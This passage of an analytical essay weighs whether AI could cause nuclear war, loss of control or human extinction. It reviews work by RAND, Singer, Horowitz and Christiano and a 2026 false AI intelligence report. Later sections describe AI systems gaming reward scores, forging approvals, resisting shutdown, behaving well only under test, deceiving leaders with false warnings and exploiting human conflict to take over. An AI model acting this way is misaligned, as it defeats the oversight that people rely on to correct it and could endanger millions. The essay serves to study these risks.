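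Leaders have often judged such advantages badly. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* notes that aggressors often start wars because they expect a quick and fairly easy victory, and that this expectation often depends on new technology. Germany counted on railways and industry in 1914. The Bush administration hoped in 2003 that precision weapons would make Iraq easy to defeat. Neither Iraq nor any country in 1914 had nuclear weapons, so these cases do little to weaken RAND's argument about two nuclear powers. They are more troubling for countries without a nuclear deterrent. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which the Brookings commentary also attributes to false hopes of an easy win, became a very large war.

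A government might also start a preventive war, attacking a rival because it feared the rival's future strength. It would have to believe that the rival was going to take the lead, that the lead would last and that an attack could do more than delay it. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival would also immediately expose the attacker to the kind of disaster it was trying to avoid. The two sides could try to negotiate instead, though a state about to become much stronger may struggle to convince others that it will keep its promises.

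If drones and software replaced soldiers, leaders might find war easier to start because fewer of their own people would die. For that to happen, the attacker's losses would have to fall a long way and stay low, even though the defender can buy drones too. Cheaper conventional weapons would not reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation. Replacing soldiers therefore seems more likely to cause additional small wars than a war between great powers, unless one of the small wars spreads.

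AI could also put many people out of work, and a leader facing angry crowds might start a conflict abroad to distract them. Scholars call this diversionary war and have long disagreed about how often it happens. The leader would have to expect the public to support the government rather than blame it for a second disaster. A crisis or a limited clash would distract the public with much less danger than a major war, and a government that fears unrest may want its troops at home.

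In the scenario closest to popular fears, an AI system might accidentally fire on a foreign ship because of a fault or because it had escaped human control. A major war would follow only if the other government treated the attack as deliberate, or decided that it had to respond anyway, and both sides then kept escalating. Governments have sometimes avoided escalation after an accidental attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not strike back.

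Horowitz writes that software poses a unique problem because a state may find it hard to convince a rival that an attack was an accident. Better communication would help, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

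Finally, decision-support tools might give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice. For this to lead to war, the leaders would have to believe the advice and act on it before advisers or other evidence corrected them. This part of RAND's case relies on human oversight and institutions, and therefore on advisers who have formed their views independently of the software.

The article's conclusion allows for more danger than it may appear to. Suppose, for illustration, that six independent routes each had a 2% chance of causing a major war over 20 years. The chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. War would still be unlikely, but the risk would be too large for any government to sensibly ignore. The routes might also reinforce one another, since an accident would be more dangerous if one side already feared that the other was about to pull ahead.

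The argument also assumes that the old restraints will keep working, but AI may affect them. Better tracking could weaken nuclear deterrence, faster operations could leave less time for crisis management, and automation bias could turn human oversight into a formality. History supports the RAND researchers' claim that leaders usually pull back, but past crises offer less guidance on whether leaders would do so with less time and worse information.

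### Why leaders would keep the nuclear decision

Peter W. Singer, an American political scientist who writes about the future of war, argues even more confidently that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, now or later. He makes this argument in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published on the website AI Frontiers in June 2026.

Some of Singer's reasons are technical. A system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist every enemy attempt to manipulate its inputs, which has proved very difficult, and there is no data from nuclear wars to train it on. But technology can improve, so Singer relies more on politics. Leaders tend to have great confidence in their own judgment and would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed it would also face public fury. Singer cites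 a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

Singer expects authoritarian leaders to be even more reluctant. China reserves the authority to launch for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. He also mentions a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about what ordinary Chinese military units want to buy, but weaker evidence about nuclear command, because a government is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

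Singer adds that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear warfare. In a conventional campaign they must find moving targets, strike them, check the results and start again, and AI speeds up each step. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets, such as cities and missile silos, that planners chose long in advance. This is less true of lorry-mounted launchers, which nuclear planners would also have to find and follow.

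The political argument is persuasive for a leader who expects to be alive to make the decision, but less so for one who fears dying in the first minutes of a war. That fear led the Soviet Union to develop Perimeter, although Soviet officials reportedly rejected a fully automatic version. Schwartz and Horowitz point to another possible motive, which is to frighten an opponent by claiming to have automated retaliation.

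Horowitz partly disagrees with Singer about authoritarian governments. He accepts that autocrats want central control and may at first distrust machines for that reason. But they often distrust their own soldiers too. An autocrat who worries that officers would refuse a launch order could see software as a way to have fewer people between himself and the weapons. Both scholars could be right, because such a system would obey the leader rather than replace him. However, it would also remove the people who might refuse to act on a false alarm.

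### How AI could make people more likely to choose war

But Singer also thinks AI is already making it more likely that people will start a nuclear war, for three reasons: arms racing, miscalculation and speed.

Singer expects the AI race to be more frightening than earlier arms races because governments believe that second place is worthless. Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, or 59% as many, yet its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, or 16%. Singer doubts that any leader would accept being that far behind in AI. A government that fears falling behind permanently may treat each advance by its rival as an emergency, whether or not a permanent lead is possible.

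Miscalculation could come from deliberate deception, software errors or people who expect too much of the software. Singer worries most about overconfidence. Before 1914 many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and four years of trench warfare proved them wrong. Many people now believe that AI favours whoever strikes first. Governments can count a rival's ships and missiles, but they have no similar way to measure its military AI or predict how two opposing systems would interact. Singer expects rival systems to meet for the first time in a real confrontation, because no country will reveal its best systems beforehand.

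Singer's point about speed concerns weapons, not advisers. Boost-glide missiles launch on a rocket and then manoeuvre towards their target, using AI-enabled navigation and control. He writes that they can avoid sensors until late in their flight, which cuts the time for a nuclear decision to under ten minutes. This is most true for a country that depends on ground radar, which cannot detect a low-flying glider until it comes over the horizon. Infrared satellites would still detect the rocket at launch, but they could not show where the glider was heading.

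Even so, less time would probably mean worse decisions. During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later discarded them. In his AI Frontiers article, Singer calls bans on AI launch "purely symbolic". He would focus on limiting hypersonic weapons, strengthening defences and teaching political and military leaders what AI can and cannot do.

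Singer and the specialists who fear accidental war agree on more than his title implies. Both expect people to make fatal decisions under pressure and with faulty information. They disagree mainly about where to direct effort, and Singer may be too quick to dismiss a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Governments that never wanted to do this would give up little under a ban, and it could still restrain a future leader who did.

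### Horowitz's costs and benefits

Horowitz does not think anyone can yet give a general answer, because there are logical arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. In his article in the *Texas National Security Review*, he instead examines when the drawbacks of nuclear AI are likely to outweigh its benefits.

Using AI in early warning carries the familiar risks of simulated training data, hacking and automation bias, and armed forces might also cut the number of watch officers. But software that recognised a launch sooner could give a president time to reason through the evidence instead of relying on instinct. Horowitz finds it hard to see why an armed force would automate the whole task, since it wants its systems to work and tests them strictly.

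Uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers and submarines could stay in the air for weeks or at sea for years, giving a country with few weapons a more secure means of retaliation. That could make its leaders less nervous in a crisis. But nobody would be on board to use judgment if something went wrong. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber, while Russian sources have speculated about building an uncrewed bomber.

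Faster conventional war could push leaders towards launch on warning, or towards letting junior commanders use nuclear weapons. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, so AI would worsen a familiar problem rather than create a new one. He concedes that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

The balance between these costs and benefits can change over time. Horowitz describes three stages in how people come to trust a technology:

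- In the first, people believe it works better than it does, and automation bias is most likely. He considers this the most dangerous stage for strategic stability.
- In the second, the technology has improved but people have become too suspicious of it. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. A suspicious commander might similarly ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.
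- In the third, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

A little too much suspicion may be useful in missile warning, because it protects against automation bias. Horowitz also expects very fast or very slow technical progress to be safer than moderate progress. Fast progress might make systems reliable sooner, and slow progress would discourage armed forces from buying them. The worst case is a system good enough to attract buyers but still full of serious faults. His optimism about fast progress may be misplaced, because if an armed force replaces its models every few months, its officers may never gain the long experience with any one system that the third stage requires.

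Judgments of the risk also depend on how people explain the absence of accidental war between the superpowers during the Cold War. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. Someone who accepts the theory and thinks the superpowers avoided accidental war mainly by luck has good reason to oppose adding AI to the system, while someone who credits training and planning can regard the new risk as manageable.

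Horowitz links risk-taking to doubts about second-strike forces, so his argument is most reassuring about the United States and less so about North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, whose leaders may feel more vulnerable. He would like nuclear states to agree to keep a human in control of launches, but recognises that the least secure governments would be the least willing to sign.

### Pledges and laws on human control

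If Singer is right, governments should find it easy to promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have made this promise several times, though its wording and legal force have varied.

| Rule or pledge | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy of the Biden administration |
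| American, British and French working paper for the United Nations, 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, with no mention of AI | Joint statement |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | A human in the loop for nuclear decisions | American law |
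| Senate Armed Services Committee text, July 2026 | A bar on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but none on AI in nuclear targeting | Approved in committee |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | A human involved in any major military operation | Described by an American official |

The two documents from 2022 have rules that stop a machine from launching weapons and also cover the sensors, intelligence reports and recommendations that inform the decision to launch. The Senate committee's text covers only the launch decision itself.

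Even the broader wording sets a low standard for advice, because it requires a person to take part but does not specify how much of that person's information may come from software or whether anyone must check it. According to Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, a draft of the State Department's 2023 declaration on responsible military AI included the broader wording, but the published version, which about 60 countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons.

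Singer cites section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement as barriers to letting machines launch nuclear weapons, but thinks the two presidents agreed easily because neither would have considered allowing it. If so, the statement is weak evidence that pledges restrain anyone, because it records what both governments already intended and no leader has yet had a strong reason to break it.

The latest understanding is broader but less precise. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under that wording, an officer who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets in a day is arguably "involved" in every strike. A week later, Udinmwen (2026)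 noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

American rules can also change quickly. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers the memorandum together with an executive order on AI security from the same week and sees a more cautious, custodial approach. The two readings are compatible, because a government can supervise AI companies more closely while adopting their products faster.

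Rocco notes in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that the memorandum also requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

Companies have tried to set their own limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, so the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The June memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

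This dispute partly weakens the claim that leaders will naturally keep control. Singer's main point still holds, because the Pentagon was not asking to let Claude launch nuclear weapons. But the department did resist an outside limit on autonomous weapons, and it can turn to other suppliers. Anthropic's conditions would also have done little to limit AI's role in advising officers, since a chatbot that summarises intelligence is not an autonomous weapon.

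### Human decisions based on machine-made information

The main objection to the sceptics is that although a president will make the final decision, that decision depends on where the president's information comes from. Shanahan describes nuclear use as the end of a long process that involves many connected systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Many conventional sensors and intelligence networks also feed into that process, or could.

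An AI error could reach nuclear planners through routine intelligence work. Suppose an analyst outside the nuclear forces asks a language model to summarise some reports, and the model adds something false. The analyst's paper goes into a wider assessment of an adversary's intentions, which other analysts then cite. By the time the assessment reaches the officers preparing nuclear options, nobody may know that AI contributed to it. Shanahan warns that there may be no time to find out in a real crisis.

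Part of this sequence seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo.

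American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were planning to board it, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which summarised CNN's account. The military discovered the error before the boarding. One source said the report had been "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

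The story relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. A boarding would not necessarily have led to war, since RAND's researchers would expect Washington and Beijing to try to contain the crisis. The sceptics can also point out that people caught the mistake in time, and that false intelligence is much older than AI. Singer mentions the mistaken claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

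But the case complicates Singer's claim in June that nobody had linked the use of AI in the Iran war to the dangers that worry researchers. It also shows the weakness of rules about human involvement. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the error occurred under direct human supervision. A person asked the chatbot the question, people planned the operation, and people would have boarded the ship. The operation would have met the requirement Bessent described in November.

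Leaders could also make mistakes by trusting information too little. Defense One (2026) reported that Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August that simple AI tools were undermining commanders' confidence in digital information. His staff had made fake recordings of him that most people could not have told from real ones. A president who doubts every video might dismiss a rival's genuine attempt to calm a crisis.

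Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current AI can amplify the blind spots in human thinking and overwhelm leaders with information. Checking each report carefully would not solve the overload, because even accurate reports can distract a president who has only a few minutes to decide. Experiments could test how readily people accept a machine's output under such pressure, and the sceptics' confidence in human oversight depends heavily on the answer.

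Shanahan proposes requiring analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and studying how AI in conventional systems could influence those assessments. Disclosure would have helped the officers who received the report about the Chinese ship, because they would have known to ask for the original evidence. But disclosure will be hard to enforce, since the Pentagon announced in January 2026 that it would give leading AI models to its three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification.

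## The view that losing control of AI is the greater danger

Most arguments about AI and war treat AI as equipment that governments own and decide how to use, though it may misread a radar, mislead a president or help to find a submarine. Many AI researchers doubt that governments will keep this control. They expect AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, outwit their supervisors and resist being switched off. In their view, war is one of several ways in which a loss of control could begin or end.

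Paul Christiano made this case in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth, and that even a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the American military. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as saying that many people would be "reasonably likely" to die in the process, and that human self-determination would end even if they survived.

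Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview titled *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slow down. The figures are roughly consistent, since a risk of about 21% a year compounds to 50% over three years. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that superintelligence built at full speed would take over well over 30% of the time, which means he has little trust in current methods of control.

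These are one expert's judgments, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. He had become more worried after AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Other AI researchers expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid AI-driven research would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

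### How training can produce the wrong goals

In Christiano's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes answers, people rate them, and training adjusts the model to give highly rated answers more often. Developers train AI agents in a similar way, often with automatic grading. An agent attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and a checker scores the result. Training responds only to the score, so if the model can raise its score without doing good work, training will reward it for that.

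An agent that learns to plan air operations in simulated wars might earn a point for every enemy radar it reports as destroyed. Its designers want it to disable air defences within the limits they have set. But it could also earn points by overstating the damage, labelling doubtful objects as radars, or striking before an officer has time to object. If the graders miss these tricks, training will reinforce them.

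An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen score. Suppose the designers reward it only for strikes that an officer has approved. It might learn to respect the officer's judgment, or it might learn to obtain approvals by any means. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, and the difference appears only when the agent gets a chance to mislead the officer or forge an approval. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats a badly chosen score and a badly generalised goal as separate reasons why AI might come into conflict with people.

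Neither failure would matter much if the agent remained weak and easy to correct. But power, money and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, and an agent cannot finish its task after someone switches it off. A capable planner might therefore resist shutdown without any hostility or instinct for survival. However, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power, because much depends on its objective and constraints.

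Testing may not show which goal an agent has learned. Christiano said that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

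The incidents that came to light in 2026 support part of this argument. AI agents attacked real computer systems and, without being asked to, deceived people who got in the way of an assigned task. One would expect this behaviour from training that rewards results more reliably than honesty. But the agents were pursuing short tasks that people had given them, which is far from a lasting ambition to take power.

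### Why competition could bring such systems into military use

A company that found that its best model was deceiving people could stop and fix it, but a rival might then take the lead. Christiano described a "race to the bottom" in which each developer reasons that if it doesn't build the next system, someone else will.

Employees of the leading companies have said something similar. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the signatories of a public letter, which now has 1,171 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to control them. It adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and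 a co-founder of Anthropic, ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools to slow development deliberately.

The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies doubt that competition will let them be careful. It doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree. It doesn't mention war, and its signers ask for the ability to slow down rather than a pause.

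Christiano does want an immediate pause, though he admitted that few people share this view. He would have companies stop training bigger models and improving their training methods until they can protect both from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the problem could take six to twelve months. His worry about theft links the race between companies to the race between states. If an adversary had stolen the key technology before Washington discovered that further development was unsafe, American leaders would have to choose between continuing anyway and letting the adversary continue alone. He called this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation.

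*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how very fast AI progress could lead to war, is more cautious about pausing. It argues that a lasting slowdown would help, but that a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret.

Armed forces under the same pressure may field AI before they finish testing it, and even more testing might not expose a system that behaves well only when tested. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risks, found that many armed forces were spending heavily on AI without clear safety standards for buying and developing it.

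In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) quotes a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an AI company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, until a "rogue swarm" of them controls the company's operations and the design of its future models. By that time, governments and armed forces may depend entirely on those models. The armed forces would already have installed the agents, so the agents would not need to break into a missile silo.

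This step is open to doubt. Maas and colleagues describe many obstacles to military adoption, including that armed forces and technology companies have different procedures and requirements, and that high-profile early failures could make militaries less enthusiastic. They expected most near-term uses to be in logistics and training. Their chapter predates the Pentagon's decision to give all its staff access to leading models, which shows that adoption can be quick, though giving staff a chatbot is very different from depending on AI to control weapons.

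### War as a result of racing

In one version of the argument, AI leads to war even though it does what its owners want. If AI automates scientific research, military technology could change faster than governments can adapt. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes two dangers. The first is that there may be no peaceful arrangement that every side prefers to fighting, for example because one state will soon be able to dominate the others and cannot convincingly promise not to. The second is that such an arrangement may exist, but leaders fail to find it because they misjudge their strength or hold out for better terms. One possible result is an attack on a rival's AI programme.

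A state could not demonstrate a revolutionary weapon without giving its rivals a chance to respond, but keeping the weapon secret would make misjudgment more likely. AI might also make dictators less dependent on human supporters, which would remove one reason to avoid an unpopular war.

This account has much in common with the specialists' concerns about arms races, since states remain the actors, but it differs in the speed and size of the changes it assumes. The essay finds it unclear whether misaligned AI, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the biggest risk from AI, and calls for more attention to all three. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much less balanced. It judges the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in a future where countries hold back each other's AI by sabotage and deterrence, as it does in every future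 without a way to halt dangerous AI development.

### War as an opportunity for an uncontrolled AI

An AI system already trying to escape human control might benefit from conflict between people. Christiano said it could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could confuse people about whether they were seeing a dangerous machine, or a government or technology company abusing its powers.

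War would add to these opportunities. Governments at war share less information with each other, give their forces more freedom and readily blame the enemy for sabotage. Each side might also refuse to switch off a suspect AI system while the enemy was still using its own.

Nuclear specialists usually imagine AI as a faulty tool, but many safeguards against faults would be much weaker against deliberate deception. Radar can expose a false alarm caused by sunlight on a satellite's sensors, but a deceptive AI would try to falsify both readings. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet alarm to be false partly because it showed only five missiles, and an AI that anticipated his reasoning would have shown him hundreds. Running new software beside the old for several years would expose many ordinary errors, but a system that recognised the trial could behave perfectly until it ended.

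A deceptive AI might not need access to the warning network. Over several weeks, it could feed leaders false evidence that an adversary was preparing to strike, which would make the next ordinary false alarm much more convincing.

But an uncontrolled AI would not necessarily have reason to seek a nuclear war. Today's models run in large data centres that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to maintain them, and a nuclear war would destroy much of this. An AI that depended on human industry would have good reason to prevent such a war, or at most to exploit a smaller one. This would change only if the AI could survive without people, or if its goals did not depend on its survival.

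### War between people and AI

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers a war in which AI systems are one side. These systems would have goals that conflict with people's, enough skill to plan against an opponent, and roughly human-level power. They would not need a government, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organised systems might fight as guerrillas inside existing states.

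He starts by observing that most conflicts don't end in war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. The standard model of bargaining shows why. In an invented example, people and AI systems dispute resources worth 100 units. People have a 60% chance of winning a war for all of them, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, people would get 60 − 10 = 50 units from a war, and the AI systems 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives people between 50 and 70 units leaves both sides better off than fighting.

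Goldstein identifies three reasons why such a bargain might fail:

- **Poor information.** If people think they have an 80% chance of winning, they will demand at least 70 units. If the AI systems think their own chance is 60%, they will demand at least 50, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and there has never been such a war to learn from.
- **Changing power.** Suppose that the AI systems' chance of winning will rise from 40% to 90% within a year. They could then demand at least 80 units, leaving people with no more than 20. People who expect this may prefer to fight now for an average of 50, unless the AI systems can make a promise that people believe.
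- **No shared limits.** Enemies sometimes agree to spare cities, respect a border or treat prisoners well, because both have something to lose. AI systems may have no cities, territory or civilians, so the two sides may find it hard to agree on limits.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and perhaps territory or citizenship for AI systems. These would do little about the false alarms that worry nuclear specialists. His model also applies only when AI's power is in a middle range. He compares conflict with a vastly stronger AI to people stepping on anthills, where there is no bargaining. The takeover that Christiano fears might happen too quickly for anyone to call it a war.

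| Scenario | Who chooses to fight | AI's part in it | What testing the AI could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool, the nuclear specialists' usual concern | Leaders with false or incomplete information | It makes errors while serving its operators | Many of the errors |
| Racing | Leaders who fear falling behind | It changes the balance of power and may work perfectly | Its strength, but perhaps no fault |
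| Opportunity | Leaders whom the AI has deceived, or the AI itself if it controls weapons | It uses human conflict to gain power | Perhaps nothing, if it recognises the test |
| People against AI | People, AI systems or both | It is one of the warring parties | How strong it is, which could prevent misjudgment |

### Objections to the takeover argument

Steckler agrees that AI agents escaping from test environments are a serious matter, but he doubts that they are early signs of rogue AI overthrowing governments by force, because military power is much harder to seize than such stories suggest. He thinks poorly controlled AI in armed forces is a nearer danger, and one that officials are more likely to take seriously. He adds that many of the remedies would also make a takeover less likely. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that a superintelligent system would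 face many physical limits before it could threaten human survival, and that researchers would have several chances to intervene.

These objections are strongest against an AI that has to capture weapons from outside, and weaker against Cotra's scenario, in which armed forces have already given the AI its access. It remains disputed whether governments would ever let one family of models become as important as that scenario requires, and whether the agents could hide their intentions for long enough.

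The two fields have done little to test each other's assumptions. In a 2018 RAND report, Geist and Lohn judged that superintelligence had only limited relevance to the future of nuclear warfare, and found little consensus on whether it was plausible. Maas and colleagues found that people who study global catastrophes, by contrast, had thought a great deal about advanced AI developed by civilians but had paid relatively little attention to its military use.

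### Nuclear catastrophe is not extinction

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who estimate the chance of "doom" from AI mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The AI scientist Yann LeCun considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, but the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%.

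Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. In extinction, every human dies. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably, but they lose all influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. The AI takeover Christiano describes is closest to permanent disempowerment, though it would probably also kill many people.

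Even if AI could cause a nuclear war, it would not follow that AI could cause human extinction, because a catastrophe can be enormous and still fall far short of extinction. Maas and colleagues set their threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions, and surveys of nuclear and AI risk have often used ten million, which is about 0.12% of the world's population of 8.2 billion. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would still leave 82 million people alive.

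### RAND's study of extinction

RAND examined that gap in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill everyone. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

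The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) sets out the study's three routes to nuclear use:

- A government could deliberately give AI a part in its nuclear decisions.
- An AI could deceive people who have authority over nuclear weapons. It might use "soft" disinformation, such as political messages suggesting that a strike is necessary, or "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data.
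- An AI could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems through computer networks, at some future time when safeguards were weak.

The researchers then considered the worst case, in which an AI launches all of the world's nuclear weapons, more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland with radiation. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most material to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The researchers concluded that some people would most likely survive and be able to rebuild the population, and they found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

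This finding is about extinction, and it is no reason to worry less about nuclear war, which Vermeer himself calls cataclysmic. Two of the three routes would work by deceiving people or bypassing them, and the argument that some people would survive doesn't make either route less likely.

The other scenarios gave less reassuring results. The researchers could not rule out extinction through engineered disease, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They considered deliberately mass-producing extremely powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but they were unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

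In every scenario, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because that would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, watch for pandemics, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and fund research on AI safety.

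### Would a capable adversary change the answer?

The main weakness of this method, as the RAND researchers acknowledge, is that it tests one weapon at a time, but an intelligent opponent could combine several. A disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. The researchers also warn that a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

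Suppose that three separate disasters each kill 99% of the people still alive. The first would leave about 82 million survivors, the second 820,000 and the third 8,200, which is still more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species. Unconnected disasters would probably leave more, because people in remote places might escape all three. A deliberate opponent could leave fewer by choosing each new method to reach the people the last one had missed.

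RAND treats having to hunt down survivors as an extra difficulty for the AI, but an AI that already governed the world could take as long as it liked. Gaining control might also require far fewer deaths than extinction. In May 1940, the Netherlands had about nine million people. German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, already close to defeat, surrendered within a day. An AI that won control in a similar way, after a war had weakened every government, could decide the fate of the survivors later, so on this argument the important threshold is the loss of control.

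The reply is logically sound, but it assumes a capability that the sceptics dispute. After a nuclear war, the AI would need working power stations, chip factories and transport, and either robots or obedient people to run them. The RAND researchers expect that if enough people die, the infrastructure AI now depends on will shut down. Erdil thinks very rapid progress is possible, but even he predicts only that by next year AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then, and if he is right, today's robots are a poor guide to what AI could build.

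RAND's result is therefore most reliable for an AI whose main weapon is the existing nuclear arsenal and which needs human industry to survive. It becomes less reliable as the assumed AI becomes more capable, because three researchers cannot list every method available to something much cleverer than they are. But assuming that such an AI would find a way is not evidence that it could. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a failure to a catastrophe, and from there to a permanent outcome, needs its own support. The incidents of 2026 provide some support for the early steps, such as deception and unauthorised access, but almost none for the claim that an AI could run an industrial economy after a nuclear war.

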